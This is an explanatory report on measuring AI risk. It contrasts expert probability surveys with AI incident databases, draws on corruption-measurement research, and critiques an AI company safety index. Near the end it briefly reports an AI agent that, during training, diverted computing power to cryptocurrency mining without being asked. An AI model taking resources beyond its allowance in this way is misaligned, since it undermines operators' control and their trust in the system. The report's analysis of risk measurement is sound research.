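# Expert perception surveys and incident data as measures of AI risk

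## What are the two ways of measuring AI risk?

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence systems will cause harm, from a phone scam with a cloned voice to a disaster that kills millions of people. Researchers measure it in two main ways. They ask experts what to expect, or they count the harms people have already reported.

The results of the two methods look very different. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of these risks, the average estimate was at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carry on as they do now. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

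The AI Incident Database is a public archive of harms and near misses. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 records that the database added between May and July 2026, numbered up to 1618. A woman in Guelph, Ontario, reportedly lost $14,000 to a deepfake of the YouTuber MrBeast. A driverless taxi reportedly entered a flooded road in San Antonio and was swept away. A name-reading system skipped some of the graduates at a college graduation in Arizona. Other records are much graver, including a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part, but they involve far fewer than a million deaths.

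The survey and the database do not contradict each other, since the experts were guessing about the years to 2030 and the database covers the past. Both come with warnings from their makers. Saeri and colleagues write that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and Atherton cautions that the clusters in his list partly reflect what he happened to research.

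### What risk is, and why nobody can read it off an instrument

The EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The definition doesn't specify how to combine them. A common way is to multiply them, so a harm with probability *p* and severity *s* has an expected harm of *p* × *s*, and the total risk is the sum over all the harms that could occur. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths and a certainty of 10 deaths both come to 10 expected deaths, though many people would treat them differently.

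We can observe whether an event happened, but we can't directly measure how probable it was. Given many similar cases, the share in which the event happened is a decent estimate of its probability, and this is how insurers price the risk of car accidents. The estimate requires a count of the harms and a count of the occasions on which the harm could have occurred. For AI, the second count is mostly missing. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates unless they have a defensible figure for exposure, meaning the amount of AI use in which the harm could have happened.

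An event that has never happened has an incident count of zero, which is consistent with a wide range of probabilities. If the panel is exactly right that one of the risks has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, there is still a 90% chance that those five years will pass without it.

Severity is hard to rate when one scale has to cover deaths, financial loss, privacy and voting rights, even though deaths and dollars can be counted. Saeri and colleagues used a five-step scale across ten areas of harm, and they ask how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression. They concede that the harms on their top step may not be equally severe. The scale put authoritarian lock-in, a regime that nobody can remove, alongside one million deaths, but it might belong with 100 million. After pilot testing, they also raised the threshold for catastrophic financial loss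 from $10 billion to $100 billion, because existing estimates suggest that some risks already do more than $10 billion of damage a year. A severity rating therefore depends partly on how someone chooses to weigh different kinds of harm against each other.

### Perception measures and experience measures

A perception measure is a figure based on what respondents believe about a risk, a country or a company. The panel's 10% is one, and corruption research has many others. In a 2026 survey for the European Commission, for example, 71% of Europeans considered corruption widespread in their country.

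An experience measure is based on what happened to respondents, or on what someone recorded as happening. The records in the AI Incident Database are an example for AI. For corruption, 5% of respondents in the same 2026 survey said they had experienced or witnessed a case in the past 12 months, according to the summary in the Anti-Corruption Portal's *Eurobarometer 2026* (2026).

In the same survey, the perception figure was 71% and the experience figure was 5%. *Close but no Cigar* (Heywood and Rose, 2014), a review of methods for measuring corruption, cites a similar gap in a 2011 survey, in which 74% of EU citizens saw corruption as a major problem and 8% said that someone had asked them for a bribe in the past year. Euronews (2025) reported that the experience figure was again 5% in 2025.

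The two questions measure different things, though some of the gap may also be exaggeration. Someone who has never met a minister can still be right that ministers sell contracts. Perception can also understate differences between places. In four candidate countries for EU membership (Albania, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Serbia), 85% of people called corruption widespread and 26% had experienced or witnessed it. Experience was about five times as common as in the EU, but perception was only a fifth higher, partly because the EU's perception figure was already 71%, which left little room for a higher one.

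Experience measures also miss cases. The survey found that five in a hundred EU citizens had come across a case of corruption, but only 21% of those people reported it. A count of official reports would therefore have picked up about one person in a hundred.

The two kinds of measure are less distinct than their names suggest. Heywood and Rose note that people who answer questions about bribery have to remember correctly and judge whether an official was really expecting money. AI incident records involve judgement too. Atherton and McGregor describe the database as a record of publicly documented allegations, whose truth the editors do not independently adjudicate. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs another archive. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models sort news stories into incidents, where AI led to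 actual harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could have. The OECD total was about 18,935 in November 2026, nearly twelve times the highest record number in Atherton's list. Most of that difference presumably comes from the rules for collecting and counting. Still, unlike a perception measure, an experience measure has to start from particular events that somebody could check.

### Three things that people call AI risk

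A figure for AI risk may measure how often AI harms people now, how carefully a company works, or how likely an unprecedented catastrophe is. Evidence about one of these can be nearly useless for measuring another.

The frequency of present harms is a matter of fact, even if nobody knows it. For example, a definite number of people lost money to deepfakes this year. The serious incidents listed in the AI Act can be counted in the same way. In the text that the European Commission reproduces, the list covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. Good records could in principle show how common these are.

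Incident counts are a poor guide to a company's safety practices, such as testing its models or securing them against theft. At least six of the records in Atherton's list concern Waymo, the driverless taxi company. That could be due to careless engineering, but Waymo also runs many taxis on public roads, and the editors had been working through older reports about autonomous vehicles. Atherton and McGregor warn that a high count for a company may just reflect a broad range of products or the way editors apply tags. Conversely, a laboratory that has released nothing could have terrible security and no incidents.

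There are no past cases from which to calculate the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe. Experts can reason from related evidence, such as what models can do in tests, but the final number is a judgement. It is also hard to tell who makes such judgements well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) examined the related question of when AI will match humans across most economically valuable work. It found that the field lacks forecasts with known outcomes against which to check the forecasters. Forecasters disagreed partly because they used different definitions, but people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reached very different conclusions about timing and risk.

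Present harms from AI and the risk of a future catastrophe can change independently. Better fraud filters at banks would reduce present harms without changing the chance that someone uses AI to build a biological weapon. So a year with few recorded incidents would not show that the surveyed experts were wrong about catastrophic risk, and a survey in which experts are very worried is not evidence that scams are increasing.

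### Validity and reliability

Validity is how well a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. Reliability is how consistent its results are when someone repeats the measurement or another rater makes it. A measure can be highly reliable but have very little validity.

Suppose a hospital's AI tool for sorting patients gave dangerous advice 40 times last year. Before anyone audits the cases, five experts estimate the number as 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11. The average is 10, and the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 9.1 to 10.9. A month later they give the same answers. The estimates are highly reliable, but they are too low by a factor of about four because all five experts had read the same newspaper article, which mentioned ten cases. Surveying fifty more readers of that article would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Five other experts who answered 10, 25,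 40, 55 and 70 would seem much less reliable, but their average would be 40, the correct number.

The same caution applies to published intervals. Saeri and colleagues report a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval indicates how much the average estimate might shift if a different group of similar experts were surveyed, so the true chance could be well outside it.

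Heywood and Rose describe a measure with high reliability but doubtful validity, the Corruption Perceptions Index. The campaign group Transparency International compiles this yearly score for each country from other organisations' surveys and expert assessments. Across 91 countries, the 2001 scores accounted for about 89% of the variation in the 2012 scores. This correlation cannot show whether corruption hardly changed in those eleven years or respondents kept repeating the reputations that countries already had in 2001. Heywood and Rose think perceptions may well reflect something real, but possibly something other than corruption.

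Records can go wrong in the same way. Two clerks with the same court files will count the same number of corruption convictions, so the count is very reliable. But a crackdown produces more convictions, at least at first, and a thoroughly corrupt government may never prosecute its friends. The count can therefore rise while corruption falls. Similarly, a closer search raised the count in the AI Incident Database this summer. Reports of manipulated election videos gave Atherton good reason to work back through Kosovo's local press, and he added more than a dozen incidents from that one small country.

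Raters can also agree, or give similar ratings year after year, for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Rater echo occurs when raters agree because they read one another or the same sources, as with the newspaper article. The halo effect occurs when an overall impression influences ratings of separate qualities, so that an admired company gets good marks for security that nobody has inspected. Anchoring occurs when an earlier figure, rank or reputation pulls a new judgement towards it.

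### Why compare AI with corruption?

Researchers have argued for decades over perception-based indices of corruption and governance, and they had better data than anyone has for AI. Corruption, like much of what matters about an AI company's safety, happens out of public view, so the indices rely on informed opinion, mainly from business leaders and country experts. Heywood and Rose describe how governments, including highly corrupt ones, can use the results politically by advertising a better rank and keeping quiet about a worse one. Global Integrity, a non-profit that had ranked countries on their anti-corruption measures, dropped its index in 2011, partly because it had concluded that a single number per country attracts headlines but does little to guide policy.

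AI risk figures are starting to have a similar influence. Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, which would probably trigger mandatory action. If governments accept that, it matters a good deal whether the 10% figure is valid.

Unlike an AI catastrophe, however, corruption happens every day, so researchers can check beliefs about it. In one study that Heywood and Rose discuss, Benjamin Olken had engineers estimate the materials and prices that went into a road project in rural Indonesia. He compared the result with what villages had officially spent, and then with what villagers believed. The beliefs were related to the missing money, but imperfectly. Someone could attempt a similar check for deepfake fraud, but not for an AI catastrophe with a million deaths, because there has not been one.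 For such a catastrophe, corruption research can still help explain how expert panels go wrong, but it provides no method for measuring how far wrong they are.

AI also changes faster than a country's level of corruption. If corruption does change slowly, a country's reputation from ten years ago may still be a fair guide. Atherton and McGregor caution that an AI product can keep its name while the underlying system changes substantially, so an expert who rates it on its 2022 reputation may be rating a system that no longer exists.

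## What do expert surveys say about AI risk, and how are the numbers made?

One of the best-known figures for AI risk is a 5% chance that AI will lead to human extinction or something about as bad. It comes from a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. The 272 experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed in late 2025 gave much higher figures for smaller disasters, and forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures for very large disasters. Much of the difference comes from whom the organisers asked and what they asked them.

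### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone from five conferences and one journal whose address it could find, and 15% took part. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so that worried researchers would have no special reason to reply. The team also paid participants around $50 each, hoping to hear from people with no strong interest in the subject.

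Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions. Nearly everyone got one of three versions of a question about extinction, plus a separate question about the chance of extremely bad outcomes, with extinction as the example. The median answer was 5% for three of these four questions and 10% for the other.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) give more detail on one question wording, which they later reused. With this wording, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%.

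The mean is about three times the median because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers. For example, ten answers of 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 64% would have the same mean and median. The median describes a typical researcher, while the mean is pulled up by the most worried ones. Giving them that influence makes sense if they know something the others don't, but less so if their views are just more extreme.

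Only 15% of the invited researchers replied, but AI Impacts has some good evidence that those concerned about AI weren't more likely to do so. About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end of the survey, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Only about 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Researchers who had thought about those effects "a little" or "very little" also gave a median of 5%, so the figure doesn't depend on the people most interested in the subject. There were some smaller biases. Women replied at about two-thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia also replied less often, but they gave higher estimates of the risk.

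This is a convincing answer to the charge of bias, but if people who can hardly remember thinking about a subject give the same answer as everyone else, the 5% may owe little to what researchers know about AI. It could just be what people write when they mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". AI Impacts doesn't claim that the forecasts are very reliable. It makes the more modest argument that the results disprove the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried, which hardly depends on whether the figure should be 5% or 2%.

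AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 and said the results were coming soon, but Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, still treated the 2023 round as the most recent large survey. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a newer survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That is a view about policy and can't be converted into a probability of extinction, since someone who puts that probability at 1% could reasonably want to stop development.

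### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts asks about several topics in more than one way because its earlier surveys showed that seemingly unimportant changes in wording affected the answers. Sarma and colleagues note that different framings of the same milestone can shift the estimated date by ten to fifteen years. The estimated date depends even more on which milestone the survey asks about. The median researcher expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but did not expect the full automation of labour until 2116.

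The extinction answers look much more stable, with medians of 5% or 10% across four wordings that varied the event and the time horizon. But all four asked for a probability in the usual way. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), describes what happened when the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting, varied the answer format. Respondents who estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%. Those who had to fill in "1 in X", and who saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, gave a median of 1 in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second.

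Examples of very rare events may lead people to give tiny odds, and a percentage box may lead them to give small whole numbers, so the smaller number isn't necessarily closer to what people believe. AI researchers might also be less easily influenced than the people in this experiment. Still, the experiment suggests that many people have no definite probability of extinction in mind before they are asked, and that agreement between similar questions is weaker evidence than it looks.

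### The panel of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues tried to get more considered answers and asked about a nearer date. They used a Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which anonymous experts see one another's answers and reasons and may revise their own. The panel gave its first ratings in September 2025. In October and November, the experts saw charts of everyone's ratings and the written comments. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

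To qualify, an expert needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI risk or governance. MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, says the panel included professors, national policymakers, risk managers from large companies and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes. Only nine worked at frontier AI companies. Experts rated only the risks they claimed expertise in, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

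For each of the 24 risks, every expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that the risk might cause over the next five years. On the scale for physical harm, "negligible" means no more than minor injuries, "minor" means worse injuries but no deaths, "substantial" means up to 99 casualties, "severe" means up to a million deaths, and "catastrophic" means more than that. On the financial scale, "severe" stops at $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level. The published chance of catastrophe is the average number of points experts put on "catastrophic".

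They did this twice, once for "business as usual", with no new protections against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and companies make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the results for the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
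| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that are good at things like deception, hacking, weapons design or copying themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the system's own goals. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or states racing to deploy AI before it is safe.

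The order of these five risks means little because their average severity scores run from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5 and the intervals for catastrophe overlap heavily. The count of 18 risks at 10% or more depends on a cut-off that Saeri and colleagues chose as a convenient reference point. They acknowledge that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across the cut-off.

The mitigation results are harder to interpret. The estimated chance of catastrophe fell by about ten points for dangerous capabilities, but it stayed above 10% for five risks and at 5% or more for all 24. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, and they concede that experts may have pictured different policies. If one expert imagined strict licensing and another a voluntary code of conduct, they were in effect answering different questions.

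Experts also disagreed most about how many points to give to catastrophe, the top of the scale, although their typical scores were close together, around "substantial". A worried minority may therefore have raised the averages, as happened with the mean in the 2023 survey. If this panel's answers for dangerous capabilities were as lopsided as the 2023 researchers' answers, the median would be about 7% instead of 21.5%.

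Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panelists were specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate forecasting, and that 79% were from North America or Europe. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and having them rate only their own field may raise the numbers further. The team traced 163 participants to 826 direct invitations and referrals, so roughly 100 of the others seem to have come through a public sign-up form or targeted outreach.

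Kestin and Soares provide an extreme example of self-selection. In March 2026 they asked the audience at a Harvard book talk for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote, almost the same extinction question as in the 2023 survey. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median before the talk was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% for AI researchers. After about an hour of talk and discussion, it was in the 60–80% band. Self-selection is probably not the whole explanation, because the question told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and only one of the seven answer bands was below 5%. The Delphi panel was far less self-selected, but nobody knows how much self-selection affected its figures.

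### Why tournament forecasts are so much lower

Saeri and colleagues mention that forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%. Their own figure for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the top of that range and over 2,000 times the bottom.

The definitions of catastrophe are very different. The tournament figures are for a catastrophe that kills about 800 million people, a tenth of humanity. In the Delphi study, a million deaths, a $100 billion loss, or authoritarian lock-in with no deaths was enough to count as catastrophic. The Delphi scale's example of catastrophic infrastructure damage is several countries without power.

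The difference in death tolls could account for a large part of the gap even without the other harms. If the chance of a disaster that kills more than *N* people is proportional to *N*^(−*a*), which is roughly the pattern for deaths in wars, then a disaster with over a million deaths is 800^*a* times as likely as one with over 800 million. That is 28 times as likely if *a* is 0.5, and 800 times if *a* is 1. An *a* of about 0.6 would explain the whole gap between 0.35% and 21.5%. Nobody knows whether AI disasters would follow this pattern, or what the right value of *a* would be.

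Asking the same people about disasters of different sizes gives better evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) did this in May and June 2026 with a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). Most of the superforecasters qualified through their results in earlier geopolitical forecasting. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the panel's first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The AI Impacts survey took about 15 minutes.

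For a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2030, the median expert gave 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. For an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, the median expert gave 62% by 2050, with a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031. Multiplying these gives a chance of about 15% by 2031. (Combining two medians like this is only approximate.)

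| Who answered | What counts as a catastrophe | By | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delphi panel, for dangerous capabilities only | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion, or comparable intangible harm | 2030 | 21.5% |
| Forecasting tournaments | About 800 million deaths | 2030 | 0.01–0.35% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Over a tenth of humanity dead | 2030 | 0.08–1% |
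| The same experts | 50 deaths or $100 billion | 2031 | about 15% |

Any event that killed a million people or cost $100 billion would also meet the threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. So if the institute's experts are consistent, their answer to the Delphi question, leaving out intangible harms, should be at most about 15% for all AI risks together. An answer near that limit would still be at least fifteen times their own figure for the largest catastrophes. A change of definition can therefore explain most of the gap between the tournaments and the Delphi panel, but it can't easily explain why the panel gave 21.5% to one risk out of 24.

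Part of the remaining difference may arise because the institute asked about a single event, while the Delphi experts rated harm over five years. The published scale does not require the money to be lost all at once. One panellist, writing about discrimination by AI in areas such as hiring and lending, expected it to be difficult to keep the cost below $20 billion a year, which comes to $100 billion over five years. An expert who added up losses this way could rate such discrimination as catastrophic, on the same level as a million deaths, without expecting any single disaster.

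The scenario also pushes the Delphi figures up. Business as usual rules out new protections, whereas a forecaster predicting what will actually happen can expect governments to act. With pragmatic mitigations, the Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities is 12%, close to the institute's 15%. Saeri and colleagues also published means, whereas the institute published medians.

The choice of respondents probably matters most at the low end of the tournament's range, which runs from 0.01% to 0.35% on the same definition. Saeri and colleagues cite research showing that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do, so the 0.35% presumably came from specialists and the 0.01% from superforecasters. If so, a panel of specialists should be compared with the 0.35%. Definitions, scenarios and averaging could plausibly explain the whole 60-fold gap between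 the panel's estimate and that figure, and the choice of respondents would explain the further factor of 35 between 0.35% and 0.01%.

The two groups hardly differ on smaller disasters. In 2026 the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, slightly higher than the experts' 62%. The two groups seem to agree that AI will probably do serious damage at some point but disagree, at least in the tournaments, about whether it could kill hundreds of millions of people within a few years.

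Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with those from forecasting platforms, "within an order of magnitude". That is a weak test, since any estimate above about 2% is within an order of magnitude of 21.5%.

### Can eighteen risks each have a 10% chance?

If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and they were independent, the chance of avoiding all of them would be 0.9^18, or about 15%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. It rises to about 93% using the published figures for the top five risks, 10% for the other thirteen, and 5% for the six risks outside the 18. Few people who work on AI risk would agree with that number. The panel's figures may be far too high, but the result also depends on the assumption that the risks are independent.

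But the risks aren't independent, and their categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon could fall under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". The list also includes racing between companies and the failure of governance, which are causes of catastrophe more than kinds of it, so one disaster might count under five headings. If every catastrophe also counted as one from dangerous capabilities, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 21.5%.

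The truth could be anywhere between these figures. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI turns out to be very hard to control. If it does, each of the 18 risks has a 40% chance of leading to catastrophe. Otherwise, each has a 2.5% chance. Each risk still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 49%.

Saeri and colleagues didn't ask experts for this joint probability, and they warn against inferring a high one from the 18 figures. The calculation therefore doesn't prove that any expert was inconsistent, especially since experts rated only their own fields and may never have considered the whole list. An expert on fraud and an expert on weapons can each give reasonable estimates for their own subject that together imply a combined estimate both would reject.

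The calculation shows that adding up the figures does not give a total risk from AI. Even the lowest possible total, a 21.5% chance of catastrophe within five years, is higher than the chance the Forecasting Research Institute's experts implied for events with as few as 50 deaths. One more question, on the chance that at least one of the 24 risks causes a catastrophe, would have shown how much the panel thought the risks overlap.

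### Asking about worries instead of probabilities

Some researchers think it is a mistake to ask for probabilities at all. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, complain that the press has widely reported earlier surveys of AI researchers despite their poor design or small samples. The 2023 survey's sample was hardly small, but they object that it treated researchers as having special knowledge of the future, and that asking for the probability of extinction conceals how uncertain and varied their views are. They also note that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or something comparably permanent.

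In June and July 2024, a team at University College London sent a survey to 99,516 people who had written recent AI preprints, and analysed 4,260 responses. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts puts the rate at 4%, which is what you get by counting only the responses analysed, and says that its own survey had the stronger method. The London team offered no payment and sampled a broader population, including people who apply AI in other sciences or study its social effects.

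O'Donovan and colleagues asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" instead of asking for a number, and sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk. The team presents this result as a corrective to the focus on extinction in public debate.

This result is evidence against the idea that AI researchers talk mainly about extinction, but it doesn't contradict the 5% median. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about scams, which are happening already. The share for existential risk also depends on how finely the team divided the answers. "Alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were separate categories, and adding them to existential risk would bring the total to as much as 8.4%, about the same as misinformation.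 The answers date from mid-2024, well before the AI systems of 2026.

Saeri and colleagues found a similar mismatch within a single panel. When all the experts chose up to three risks that concerned them most, overreliance on AI ranked eighth out of 24. It ranked twentieth in the severity ratings, which came only from those with relevant expertise. A ranking of experts' concerns therefore can't be used as a ranking of probabilities.

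### The choice of respondents

O'Donovan and colleagues also compared their researchers with the British public. Among the researchers, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the UK public, the figures were 57% and 28%. Yet both groups chose the same top three from a list of possible harms: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

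Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, found a similar gap with more specific questions. They gave 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public random selections from 71 short scenarios, such as AI creating many jobs or AI seeing humans as a threat. People rated how likely each scenario was within ten years, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how they felt about it overall. The experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did. In forming an overall opinion, the experts gave risk about a third of the weight they gave benefits, while the public gave it about half.

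Despite these results, the public in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 35% chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050, barely half of what the experts and superforecasters gave. People can find AI more threatening in their own lives and still think a large disaster less likely, perhaps because they expect less from the technology.

"AI expert" also covers groups that may have quite different views. AI Impacts surveyed people who publish AI research, while Saeri and colleagues surveyed people who work on AI risk. Risk specialists have thought more about the question, but many presumably entered the field because they were already worried. Kestin and Soares raise the possibility that people who think the dangers are small are more likely to become AI researchers.

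## How do expert panels grade AI companies on safety?

The surveys in the last section asked about AI as a whole, but regulators, investors and customers often want to know which companies are being careful. The best-known attempt to tell them is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts give nine AI companies letter grades. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, particularly from AI. The top company got a C+ in the fourth edition, published in July 2026.

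### How the index works

The Future of Life Institute chose the companies mainly for the capability of their models, and made sure to include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Its staff then gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, which are specific topics such as watermarks on AI-generated images or bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws). For each indicator, the reviewers got an evidence sheet with a definition, a rationale and a summary of what each company had done.

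Some of the evidence came from a 35-question survey of the companies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't. Answering the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators.

The indicators belong to six domains. Reviewers gave each company one grade in each domain that matched their expertise, and they could weight the indicators within a domain however they liked. The grading scale described absolute standards, so in principle every company could have earned an A. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domain scores.

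| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
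| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The institute appears to have rounded the overall letter grades down. A B- is worth 2.7, so Anthropic missed it by 0.04. If the institute had rounded to the nearest grade, Anthropic would have a B-, xAI and DeepSeek would have a D- (worth 0.7), and only Mistral would have failed. Two of the headline results, that no company beat a C+ and that three companies failed, depend on this rounding. The rounding is also inconsistent, since OpenAI's 2.28 is a C in the table and a C+ in the text.

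The institute keeps the individual grades confidential. This may make reviewers more frank, but it also means that outsiders can't tell whether a C reflects general agreement or a split between As and Fs. They also can't calculate an interval like those Saeri and colleagues published for their panel. Some of the gaps in the table are too small to matter. If five reviewers graded every domain, one reviewer raising one grade from D to D+ would add 0.01 to a company's score, which is the whole difference between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is far too large to explain this way.

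### What the grades rest on

Most of the evidence comes from what companies choose to disclose, supplemented by news reports and outside tests. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it can't verify the companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also concedes that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. In the governance domain, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all got an F. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at these companies, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there.

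This matters most for security. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using only what the companies had published. The average score was 53% overall but 17% for protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. Eleven companies scored zero for this. A zero could mean that a company's security is poor, or that it sensibly doesn't describe its defences in public. Wang and colleagues write that "companies themselves control their scores by deciding what information to publish". The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade spending on the security of model weights, because companies rarely disclose it.

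Disclosure can also hurt a company. OpenAI was the only one of the nine to explain how outside testing relates to its internal use of new models, and it admitted that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad internal use. The index reports this as a weakness, which seems fair. But the other eight companies may do the same or worse, and nobody can criticise them for it specifically because they haven't explained what they do.

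The reviewers' own views matter too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI. This probably lowers the grades for existential safety, where no company got better than a D+. It's less clear that it changes the order of the companies, though it can't help Mistral, whose leaders tend to play down extreme risks. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, but a company could reject that policy and still be careful.

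Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The claim has some basis, because one indicator covers whether users can remove a model's safeguards, but another, on privacy, favours companies whose models customers can run on their own machines. Z.ai also releases the weights of its best models, and it got a C- for current harms where Mistral got an F, so open weights can't fully explain Mistral's grades.

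### Incidents as one indicator among 37

Until 2026, the "current harms" domain consisted of seven indicators, mainly scores on safety tests and measures such as watermarking and privacy. None of them recorded harm. The 2026 edition added an indicator on military use and another called "Major Safety Incidents & Response", which covers publicly reported incidents with serious actual or potential harm and how the company reacted.

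The entries cover very different kinds of incidents. OpenAI's include a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people. Twelve employees had reportedly flagged the suspect's conversations with ChatGPT and recommended telling the police, but OpenAI only banned the account. Mistral's entry is about hackers who stole its source code, which mainly harmed Mistral itself. Alibaba's is about an AI agent that, during training, diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency without being asked. Alibaba's researchers reported this in their own paper. The sheet doesn't adjust for how many people use each company's products.

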